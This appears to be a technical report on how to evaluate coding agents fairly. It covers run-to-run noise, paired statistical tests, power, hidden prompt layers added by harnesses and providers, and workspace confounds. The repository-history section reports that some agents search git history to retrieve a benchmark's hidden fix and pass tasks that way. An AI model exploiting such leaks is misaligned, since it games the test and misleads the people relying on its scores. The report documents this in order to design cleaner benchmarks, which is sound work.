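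The best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, but someone comparing two published scores usually has only one run behind each. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same configuration will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. A gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same in two configurations and rose in the other four. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower in one harness and 15 lower in the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may get scores that still vary and understate what the model can do.

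More capable models are not always more consistent from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work on evolving web applications, includes three runs each of several recent closed models. The standard deviation of Claude Fable 5's grade was 0.004, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, which is 25 times the gap between those two models' grades. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only three runs.

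### The rerun as a control

Liu and Han compared reruns with harness swaps by counting flips, which are tasks that passed in one of two runs and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both reruns and harness swaps, and 26% for model swaps. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of 445 tasks, reruns flipped 6 to 8% of tasks and harness swaps flipped 7 to 8%.

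Pass rates change much less than the flip rate might suggest because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 368 of the 445 tasks in one run and 374 in the next. At a flip rate of 7%, about 30 tasks changed their result. If 18 of them went from fail to pass and 12 from pass to fail, the total would rise by 6.

The flip rate also shows how noisy a score is. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a task the agent passes half the time and 4% for one it passes 98% of the time. The variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), half the probability of a flip, so the score from a run over N tasks with flip rate f has a variance of f/(2N). For f = 13% and N = 500, the standard deviation is 1.1 points, within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

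Equal flip rates for reruns and harness swaps are weaker evidence that the harnesses are equal than they may seem. If the probability of passing a task is p in one harness and q in the other, the chance of a flip between harnesses exceeds the average chance of a flip between reruns in each harness by (p − q)². A harness that raised the probability of success by 10 points on every task would therefore raise the pass rate by 10 points, but the flip rate between harnesses would be only 1 point above the rerun average. Flip rates are better for detecting whether two harnesses succeed on very different tasks.

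Liu and Han found no sign of that. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases where two harnesses got different results on the same task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in the other 7, about what chance would give. The overlap in which files agents edited was also about the same after a harness swap (0.79, where 1 means identical sets of files) as after a rerun (0.80), and lower after a model swap (0.74).

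Reruns cost money, so some researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), running every combination three times would have taken 96 runs and about $7,500. The researchers instead ran the eight unmodified baselines and 9 of the 24 modified versions three times each. They ran the other 15 versions once and judged each result against the variation between runs of the matching baseline. This is valid only if the modifications don't change how much scores vary, so they repeated the nine modified versions to check.

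### A paired test

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose agent A passes 20 of 45 tasks and agent B passes 26. They agree on 39 tasks, and B alone passes the other six. The 39 agreements contain no information about which agent is better. If the agents were equally good at each task, every disagreement would be as likely to favor A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that all six would favor the same agent is

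2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that all six favored A instead. This calculation is McNemar's exact test. The result is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five disagreements, all in B's favor, would give 0.0625, which is above the threshold, and six disagreements split five to one would give 0.22.

Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both agents and others are easy for both. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated 20 and 26 passes as results from two separate sets of tasks, the same difference would have a probability of about 0.2.

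In a larger example, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 372 of 391 tasks in Claude Code and 364 in mini-SWE-agent. The results differed on only 14 tasks, 11 of which passed only in Claude Code, and the test gives p = 0.057.

A difference that is significant in one run can lose its significance when another run is included. OpenCode's 3.4-point lead over mini-SWE-agent in the second run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a p-value of 0.008. Comparing three pairs of harnesses makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance, so Liu and Han multiplied this smallest p-value by three. The corrected value, 0.024, was still significant. With the first run included, in which scores were nearly level, the corrected p-value was 0.16.

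Even with one run of each agent, McNemar's test accounts for the ordinary randomness of sampling, because each task is a separate draw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it argues that, without measuring how much each method varies from run to run, a small p-value from one run of each can't establish that the methods differ. But the test doesn't account for anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a change at the provider, and one run of each agent isn't enough to detect it. Alternating the two agents' runs reduces this risk, since such a change will then tend to affect both. Liu and Han did this when they compared two limits on the length of OpenCode's replies.

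### How small a difference a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. On 45 tasks, McNemar's test can reach significance only with at least six disagreements, even if all of them favor the same agent. Two runs in different harnesses disagree on about 14% of tasks, which gives only a 62% chance of six or more disagreements, so no harness effect could be detected with 80% power at that rate. An effect of 13 points would be detected about half the time.

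A single run can just as easily give a false impression of a difference between harnesses. In the first run with the model HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed 26 of the 45 tasks and OpenCode passed 21, a gap of 11 percentage points. In the second run, all three harnesses passed 24.

Liu and Han calculate that, with about 445 tasks and one run of each harness, the test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 5 points. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it can detect a difference of 3.7 points with the same power, because that model's runs disagree on fewer tasks. Many published improvements are smaller than that.

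Repeating the runs makes smaller differences detectable. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of runs each agent needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference requires 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference requires 36.

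### New runs and new tasks

That formula only tests which agent would do better on the same 500 tasks if both ran many times. Evaluators usually want to know which agent is better at this kind of work, and the tasks are only a sample of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) therefore separates the randomness in an agent's answers (prediction noise) from the randomness in which tasks the benchmark includes (data noise).

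Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each model's answers never change between runs. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them would produce the same scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

For two agents that each make K runs over N tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(D + P/K) / N

D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents' chances of success, and P is the sum of their average within-task variances. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The standard deviation between runs leaves out D, which is why Wang criticizes the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper.

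Extra runs still help a lot when the agents are similar, because most of the difference between their results is then prediction noise. In a SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

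Repeated runs can also mislead an evaluator who counts every trial as separate evidence. If an agent always passes 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, ten runs produce 1,000 trials but only 100 separate observations. Treating the trials as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure for new tasks is 5 points.

A clustered bootstrap avoids this mistake by keeping all the trials of a task together. A program randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, with replacement. It includes every run by both agents on each drawn task, computes the difference in pass rate and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Liu and Han used 10,000 repetitions on their hard tasks. For OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the interval runs from 4 to 26 points. The lead is probably real,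 but its size is very uncertain. If tasks from the same codebase tend to succeed or fail together, the evaluator should draw whole codebases instead of single tasks.

### Showing that two agents are about equal

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equal, because a very small test would rarely detect a real difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method is then to compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin in both directions. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

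With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han found no significant difference between harnesses on either DABstep or a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, every 90% interval lies within 2 points of zero, so any difference is small. But on DABstep, the interval for Claude Code against OpenCode runs from −3.4 to +5.4 points, so a 5-point lead is still possible.

A difference can also be real but small. Claude Code's 2-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 has a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.9 points, which suggests that the lead is real and rules out a lead as large as 5 points.

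The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, since afterward it is easy to pick one that the interval fits. Liu and Han first set theirs at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the larger set of tasks had run, which made equivalence harder to show. They publish the intervals for readers who prefer another margin.

### A noise check on the 7.8-fold ratio

Zhang and colleagues reported a harness variance 7.8 times the model variance, which was only 2.37 squared points. Random variation between runs adds to both variances and could account for a large part of the model variance. The check that follows is this report's own calculation.

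Each combination of model and harness had two runs of 100 tasks, or 200 trials. Suppose reruns flip 13% of tasks, the median on Liu and Han's hard tasks. The variance within a task is half of that, 0.065 per trial, so each of the nine average scores has a noise variance of 0.065/200, or 3.25 squared percentage points. Zhang and colleagues compute the variance over three models by dividing by three instead of two, which reduces the expected noise contribution by a third, to about 2.2, nearly all of the reported 2.37. If this estimate is right, the experiment hardly measured any difference between the models, and a ratio that divides by this variance means very little.

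But the flip rate comes from a harder set of tasks and other models, so it may be wrong for this experiment. Zhang and colleagues also publish the scores of the separate runs, which allow a direct check. In all nine combinations, the two runs' scores are either identical or 1 point apart. These differences imply a noise variance of only about 0.17 squared points per average score. Subtracting that much noise from both variances would leave the ratio at about 8.

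Such close agreement is surprising. With a flip rate of 13%, two runs of 100 tasks would differ by about 3 points on average, and the chance that all nine pairs would be within 1 point is roughly 1 in 25,000. Even with the smallest standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, adjusted for the smaller number of tasks, the chance would be about 1 in 500. Zhang and colleagues call these the "final runs" but don't explain how they chose them. If they chose them from a larger set of runs, the published scores could understate the noise.

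The harness effect holds however this is resolved. Every model scored at least 8.5 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, which is more than three times the standard error even with the higher noise estimate. The ratio of 7.8 is much less certain, because it also depends on a very small model variance.

### Many runs of one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied chance variation by repeating one task hundreds of times. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and may run 40 experiments to improve it. A grader then tests the finished program on a million flights the agent has not seen. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scores 0.7148.

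The researchers ran each of three harnesses (Pi, OpenCode and Hermes) 52 times with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). They excluded ten runs that broke the task's data rules. The average scores of the six harness-model pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the median standard deviation within a pairing (0.0107). Imprecise grading explains very little of the variation within pairings, since its standard error was about 0.0005.

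With so many runs, they could work out what a smaller study would have concluded. They took two pairings that shared a model and compared the averages for every possible draw of three runs from each. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the draws, depending on the pairings. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

They estimate how many runs are needed with nearly the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues. Detecting the widest gap between two harnesses would take about 39 runs per harness with GLM-5.3, a larger model they tested in a follow-up, and about 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash. More runs could be needed, because they chose the widest gaps after seeing the results. These counts can't be compared directly with the 9 runs for a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, where each run covers 500 tasks.

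The design can detect larger effects. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. Even so, the smaller model would win 28% of comparisons based on a single run of each.

A single task can't establish which pairing is better in general. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the spread between the six pairings shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021. Part of the original ranking therefore reflected how well the programs suited one year's flights.

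Someone who wants a good program needs far fewer attempts than someone who wants to rank the agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one that scored best on a separate set of labelled flights. The median result was 0.0081 better than with a single attempt, which is more than the widest gap between harnesses on either of the two original models. Ten attempts raised the gain to 0.0136. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad results, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

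This policy depends on a reliable way to tell good outputs from bad ones. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. A user could achieve the 52.9% rate only by recognizing the correct patch without the hidden tests.

Reporting only an agent's best run also tends to overstate its pass rate. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will average about 2.3 points above the agent's true pass rate. If a developer publishes that run next to a single run of an equally good competitor, the developer's agent will usually appear better.

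## What counts as the same prompt

In the first SWE-bench experiments, a model read one prompt and wrote one reply, so it was clear what the prompt was. An agent's model receives new input at every step, and the original bug report soon makes up only a small part of what it reads. Evaluators who write that two agents had identical prompts can therefore mean different things.

"The same prompt" may mean only that both agents received the same task text, such as the same bug report, whatever else came with it. A stricter definition requires the whole first request to the model to match, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and any template around the task. The strictest requires every later request in the trial to match as well.

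No comparison of agents can count on meeting the strictest requirement, because the input changes as soon as two trials take different paths, and even reruns of one configuration usually diverge within the first reply. An evaluator can still hold constant the rule that produces the input. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the function c stays the same, while the state s, and therefore the text c(s), differs between trials.

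A harness that applies the same rule to two models can send them different text if they behave differently. In Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, Claude 4 often ran one command per reply when it could have run several. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably change this, so the company made its harness add a message headed "EFFICIENCY TIP" whenever a reply contained only one tool call. A model that already groups its commands would never receive the tip.

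Comparisons of finished products usually keep only the task text the same. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw and four other agent harnesses on 350 code repairs, using a shared task prompt. Each harness kept its own system prompt, tool definitions, memory and stopping rule, because these are parts of the harnesses being compared. A shared task prompt is enough for a buyer, since the system prompt comes with the product. But someone measuring a single component needs the first input to be the same apart from that component. Otherwise another difference, like the worked example in SWE-agent's prompt, can account for part of the gap in results.

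### The task's share of the input

Liu and Han's measurements show that the task text can be only a small part of the input. The figures below are averages for GLM-5.3-Flash on their 45 hardest tasks. The issue statement is the bug report or feature request.

| Tokens | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 17,134 | 7,579 | 1,382 |
| Issue statement | 554 | 554 | 554 |
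| Issue statement as share of first request | 3% | 7% | 40% |
| Average request over the whole trial | 75,286 | 35,039 | 45,897 |
| Issue statement as share of average request | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The rest of the first request is the preamble, which consists of the system prompt and tool definitions that the harness sends with every call. It comes to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode. Liu and Han count 829 tokens for mini-SWE-agent, including a template it wraps around the issue statement. The template has 2,860 characters, more than the average issue statement (2,049). If both have the same ratio of characters to tokens, the template accounts for nearly all of the 829 tokens.

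Claude Code and OpenCode both send the issue statement, unchanged, as their entire first user message, but their first requests differ in length by more than 9,500 tokens, about 17 times the length of the task. An evaluator who compared only the first user messages would miss this difference and conclude that only mini-SWE-agent had a different prompt.

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent had nearly equal average pass rates on the larger set of tasks, so a large difference in text doesn't necessarily produce a large difference in score. The text sizes show only how much an evaluator leaves uncontrolled by fixing just the task text.

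### Who adds the rest

| Layer | Who adds it | Whether an evaluator can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Harness maker | In the code of an open harness, otherwise only by capturing requests |
| Tool definitions | Harness maker, or the model's provider for tools that run on its servers | Same as above, but the provider's own wording can stay hidden |
| Benchmark template | Benchmark maker or evaluator | Yes |
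| Adapter text | Whoever connects the harness to the benchmark | Yes, if the adapter is public |
| Repository instruction files | The project's developers, the evaluator or an agent | Yes, but the harness may or may not load them |
| Mid-run reminders | Harness maker | Only in later requests or in the harness's code |
| Budget notices | Evaluator, harness maker or provider | Not if the provider's server writes them |
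| Reasoning-effort setting | Evaluator, or a default of the harness or provider | The setting, if the request contains one, but not how the server uses it |

Using one harness for every model doesn't guarantee that all these layers match. OpenCode chooses its system prompt by matching the model's name against a list of patterns. Every model in Liu and Han's study received the default prompt, so this didn't affect their comparison. In another study, the same version of OpenCode could give two models different instructions, and the evaluator would attribute to the model an effect that came partly from the prompt. An evaluator who serves a model under an alias could also change its instructions by accident.

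Settings that accompany the text are harder to compare, because the same field can work differently on different servers. Claude Code requested the effort level "xhigh" from the Qwen models that Liu and Han ran on their own machines, while OpenCode requested none. This difference was not a confound, because the serving software ignored the field. Liu and Han confirmed this with a test prompt and found that the amount of reasoning per step differed by only 3 to 6% between the two harnesses. By contrast, the HY4-Preview provider's server turns reasoning on when a request leaves the field out.

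### Instruction files in the repository

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might explain how the code is organised, which command runs the tests and which conventions to follow. Harnesses load these files automatically, but they don't all look for the same filename. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore saved the instructions as AGENTS.md for Codex and Qwen Code and as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026). If they had used the same filename in every sandbox, the workspaces would have matched exactly, but some of the models might never have received the instructions.

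The study compared three conditions: no file, a file written by the agent itself, and a file written by the project's developers. The four pairings of agent and model attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no developer-written files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that do. The agents worked from the same text in the developers' condition but not in the self-written condition, where each agent produced its file with its own recommended command and model.

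Neither kind of file changed the pass rate significantly. With self-written files, it fell by an average of 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. With the developers' files, it rose by 2.4%. The developers' files did better than the self-written ones (p = 0.038), but the difference is not significant after correction for the four comparisons (p = 0.15). Agents followed the files' instructions, and with the files they explored and tested more and cost over 20% more on average.

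*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, in 288 trials of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. An equivalence test could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 points, so a 5-point benefit is still possible. A real AGENTS.md never turned a near miss into a pass. The agents failed because they designed or connected the new code badly, and such a file could not have supplied the knowledge they lacked. The tasks on the border between passing and failing also differed between the two agents. A researcher who tests only one agent can therefore select tasks on which a file could help that agent and get a result that doesn't carry over to another.

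### What laboratories and evaluators add to the question

AI companies usually publish benchmark scores with little detail about the prompts behind them. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, is an exception. It covers two benchmarks of difficult web-search questions, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, and includes the text around each question. This text includes instructions to plan first, the sentence "You may need to run many searches, this is totally fine", and a request for a short final answer between tags that the grader can find. An outside evaluator who sent only the question would test Claude without the encouragement to keep searching or the answer format.

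The guide also sets the effort level to "max", gives the model a budget of 3 million tokens and supplies instructions for compaction, in which a separate model call replaces a long conversation with a summary. The instructions require the summary to repeat the original question and the answer format word for word. Li writes that without them, the model often asks the user to restate the question during long tasks, and that trial scores zero. The instructions matter most when compaction happens often. Anthropic's latest DeepSearchQA score involved no compaction, so they can't have contributed to it.

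Li says differences in harness configuration are a common reason outside evaluators get lower scores, which is plausible. But the guide has no experiment that removes one element at a time, so we can't tell how many points the encouragement, the budget or the summary instructions each contribute. Its worked example has three sample questions, and the model answered all of them correctly.

The prompt can also change at the same time as the model. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects Anthropic's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. The last two are 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.42% for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic noted that it had modified the prompt for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 score is an average over 25 trials, which removes most of its chance variation, but averaging doesn't show how much of the half-point gain came from the prompt change.

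Independent evaluators add text too. Epoch AI, a research group, runs models on SWE-bench Verified with a fairly simple prompt that gives the issue, the repository, the token budget and the available tools, and tells the model not to modify the tests. Epoch AI publishes the full prompt in its log viewer, so anyone can compare it with another evaluator's.

Without such disclosure, readers can see that two evaluations differed but not why. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that four companies published with new models in one week. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie lists the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets and scoring as possible causes. Prompt wording is part of the harness and may have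 contributed, but nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

### What the Claw-SWE-Bench adapter adds

On Claw-SWE-Bench, OpenClaw with GLM-5.1 scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a fuller one. This is the largest difference here that looks like a prompt effect. The minimal adapter started OpenClaw in the task's container, sent it the issue description, blocked unfair web searches and asked for the finished patch as text in the final reply.

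The full adapter changes several things at once. It resets the code to the right starting point and removes later changes from the project's history so the agent can't look up the fix. It then sends a much longer task prompt, which gives examples of shell commands, forbids changes to the tests and sets out eight phases of work, from rewording the problem to a final review. The agent edits the files directly. When it stops, the adapter computes the patch from the changed files, excluding any that the harness created for its own use.

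Most of the gain seems to come from how the adapter collects the answer. A text patch needs exact line numbers and surrounding lines, and 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter could not be applied to the code. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5% failed this way.

By a rough calculation, invalid patch formatting could explain about 43 points of the 54-point gap. About 108 of the minimal adapter's 350 patches could be applied, and 67 of those (62%) passed. If the others had passed at the same rate once their format was repaired, the minimal adapter would have scored 62% instead of 19.1%. This estimate may be too high, because a model is more likely to write a valid patch for a short, easy fix. The remaining 11 points or so could come from the eight-phase prompt, from being able to edit and test the actual files, or from something else in the adapter. Zheng and colleagues warn that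 their experiment doesn't measure the contribution of any single part.

The result shows that an evaluator can give an agent the right task text and still mostly measure how well the agent writes patches by hand. It is therefore poor evidence that better wording can quadruple a score.

### Capturing the full prompt

The code of an open harness shows what it should send to the model. An evaluator can record what it does send by routing its requests through a proxy, a program that saves each request before forwarding it to the provider. The evaluator then runs both agents on the same task and compares the system prompt, tool definitions, messages and settings in their first requests. Later requests show reminders added mid-run and any history the harness has dropped. To check whether the harness selects its instructions by model name, the evaluator can change only the name and capture the first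 request again.

A proxy can also alter the prompt. For HY4-Preview, Liu and Han used a proxy that set the reasoning field explicitly and moved the system messages Claude Code inserts during a conversation into the preceding user message. The words and their order stayed the same, but their role changed from system to user. Evaluators should therefore record both what enters the proxy and what leaves it.

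The transcript a harness saves is not a reliable record of what the model received. Liu and Han's transcripts lacked the system prompts and tool definitions of Claude Code and OpenCode. The Claude Code transcripts also contained text the model had never received, because a conversion program had added extra data to every tool result, roughly doubling its length.

Token counts provide a check that doesn't depend on transcripts. Providers report how many tokens each request contained, so Liu and Han subtracted the length of the issue statement from the count for the first request to get the size of the preamble. They also rebuilt the average request from its known parts and compared the total with the provider's count. For Claude Code, the two agreed only if the harness was assumed to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it, which Liu and Han had not observed directly. Even then, the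 estimates for the three harnesses were off by 6 to 13%. The method is accurate enough to detect thousands of missing tokens, but not a one-line instruction.

None of these methods fully shows what a provider adds on its own servers. In Li's guide, the request for Anthropic's code-execution tool contains little more than a name and version number. The server supplies the tool's description, which includes a time limit that leads the model to split long searches into shorter pieces. The token budget is only a number in the request, and the server informs the model of it. The server can also run many rounds of tool use within a single request, so a proxy records one exchange even though the model has read and acted many times. If the provider includes its additions in the reported token count, the evaluator can tell that something was added, but not what.

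A different model from the one requested may answer a prompt. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When the screening flagged a prompt in Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event. An evaluator who checks only that two requests match could therefore compare answers from different models without noticing.

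An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can avoid most unseen changes to the prompt, because they control the serving software and can log the exact text that enters the model. With a hosted model, they can confirm only that they sent matching requests.

### Tool names and tuned prompts

Identical wording sometimes creates different conditions. In Claw-SWE-Bench, OpenClaw has a setting that turns off its web tools, but GenericAgent, another of the five harnesses, does not. With the standard prompt, GenericAgent would have had web tools that the others lacked, so Zheng and colleagues added three lines that name its tools and tell it not to use the web ones. This was a reasonable choice, although an instruction is weaker than a setting that turns the tools off. Liu and Han first banned web access in the prompt and later enforced the ban by blocking the network.

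The exception affects the study's headline result, a 27.4-point spread between harnesses with Qwen 3.6-flash, from OpenClaw's 66.0% to GenericAgent's 38.6%. The four harnesses with exactly the same task prompt have a spread of 18.6 points, with nanobot lowest at 47.4%. Nothing suggests that the three extra lines caused the 8.8-point gap between GenericAgent and nanobot, but the design can't rule out an effect. Running all five harnesses with the network blocked and without the extra lines would remove this confound.

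The same prompt can also use up more of one agent's turn limit than another's. The shared prompt requires eight phases of work, including running existing tests and writing a script that reproduces the bug. Hermes allows up to 300 turns, zeroclaw 50 and nanobot 30. Nanobot had the lowest score with GLM-5.1, 60.9%, possibly because the long procedure used up turns it needed for the repair. However, the harnesses count turns differently, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test a shorter prompt.

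A prompt tuned on one of the compared models can favor that model even when every model receives exactly the same text. In 2024 Anthropic described its harness for SWE-bench Verified as "optimized for updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet". If a competitor's model ran in that harness, both models would get the same first input, but the instructions would have been adjusted only for Claude. The influence can also be indirect. Epoch AI describes its prompt as close to the one the SWE-bench developers use for their shell-only runs, which in turn resembles prompts used with Anthropic's models. The wording is therefore not independent of the models under test, though this doesn't show that Claude benefits from it.

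To test whether a prompt favors the model it was tuned on, an evaluator can tune a second prompt on the other model with the same effort and run both models with both prompts. Suppose model A passes 60% of tasks with its own prompt and 57% with B's, while model B passes 60% with its own and 55% with A's. A leads by 5 points when both use A's prompt, trails by 3 when both use B's, and ties when each uses its own. An evaluator who used only one of the prompts would give both models identical instructions and report a winner, but the winner would depend on which prompt was used. Detecting effects of this size takes several hundred tasks or repeated runs.

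Part of a tuned prompt's advantage may also be luck. A developer who tries ten equally good wordings on the benchmark and keeps the best inflates the score as much as one who publishes only the best of ten runs. A fresh run with the chosen wording removes this inflation, but not the advantage from fitting the wording to those tasks. To avoid both, the developer has to choose the wording on tasks outside the benchmark.

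## What counts as the same workspace

Two agents start in the same workspace if any command would give both of them the same result in about the same time. Evaluators usually try to achieve this by starting each agent in its own container, created from the same image, which is a stored snapshot of files and installed programs. But each container uses its host machine's clock, processors, memory and network connection, so the image fixes only part of the workspace.

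| Part of the workspace | Does the image fix it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files | Yes | Setup scripts can download newer files |
| Repository history | Yes | It may include the fix |
| Installed software | Partly | Harnesses bring their own programs, and agents download packages during the trial |
| Processors and memory | No | Hosts differ in size and in how they enforce limits |
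| Clock | No | A test that depends on the date can start to fail |
| Network | No | An agent may be able to look up the answer |
| Leftovers from earlier trials | Only if each trial gets a new container | Shared caches and saved harness settings can persist |

### Fixes in the repository history

In the Django task, the agent should see only the code as it stood before the fix. Git, which records a project's history, can keep later commits (saved changes) even after the benchmark maker restores an older version of the files. An agent that runs `git log` or `git show` may find the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent searched the history for the bug's issue number, read the original fix and passed. A developer investigating the same bug might well search the history too.

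In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to later commits matters on SWE-bench Pro. They ran each model in the public containers, which still held those commits, and in copies with the same files but the later commits removed.

| Pass rate (%) | Public containers | Later commits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 |
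| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

The other 11 models' scores changed by less than 2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 points above Opus 4.5 in the public containers and 3.1 points below it in the cleaned ones. The two models had identical workspaces in each comparison, so an identical workspace can still favor an agent that reads the history. The prompt also affects scores. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing, its score in the public containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%.

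Zheng and colleagues found the same leak in SWE-bench Multilingual. The program that built the images cleaned the history of Python projects only. For the other languages, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. After a full cleanup, none of the eight models run in OpenClaw scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.

Evaluators disagree about how much history to delete. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* replaces all of it with a single commit, partly because an older commit can also contain the fix when a bug has returned. Gupta and colleagues keep the history up to the starting point, which a real developer would have. *SWE-Time* (2026) keeps the earlier history because its agents must trace when a fault entered the code.

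Banning the commands is a weaker solution. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) disallows `git log` and `git show` through the harness's settings where possible. For other harnesses, it marks a successful trial as failed if the agent used either command. So an agent in one harness is refused the command and can try something else, while an agent in another fails the trial, perhaps for a harmless look at old commits. Other commands, such as `git diff` against a newer branch, can reveal the same fix.

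### Software that changes, and software that harnesses bring

An image can go out of date without changing, because many tasks download packages or read web pages during a trial. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release and found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. Twelve of these had drifted, meaning something outside the benchmark had changed. Eight had an unsuitable environment, usually too little memory or time. An agent tested in January and one tested in June could therefore have attempted different tasks under the same name. Drift can also make a task easier. In one task about formatting a document, a broken build left the tests without the correct answer, and they accepted outputs they should have rejected. After the repair, the task's average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

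Harnesses also need software of their own. Claude Code crashed on some Terminal-Bench images because they lacked procps, a small package of tools for listing running programs. The company Z.ai added procps, made other repairs to the images, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. The original images were the same for every harness but put Claude Code at a disadvantage.

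Installing the software a harness needs can cause another mismatch. Dan and colleagues patched the images on which Pi or OpenCode wouldn't install and used the patched images for all three harnesses. But Pi and OpenCode put their own version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, ahead of the one the grader used. In 13 trials the agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's version, and the tests crashed. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a desktop, puts the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes. This keeps the harness's software out of the task's workspace, but it doesn't suit a product designed to run inside the project's environment.

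### Memory, processors and the kill limit

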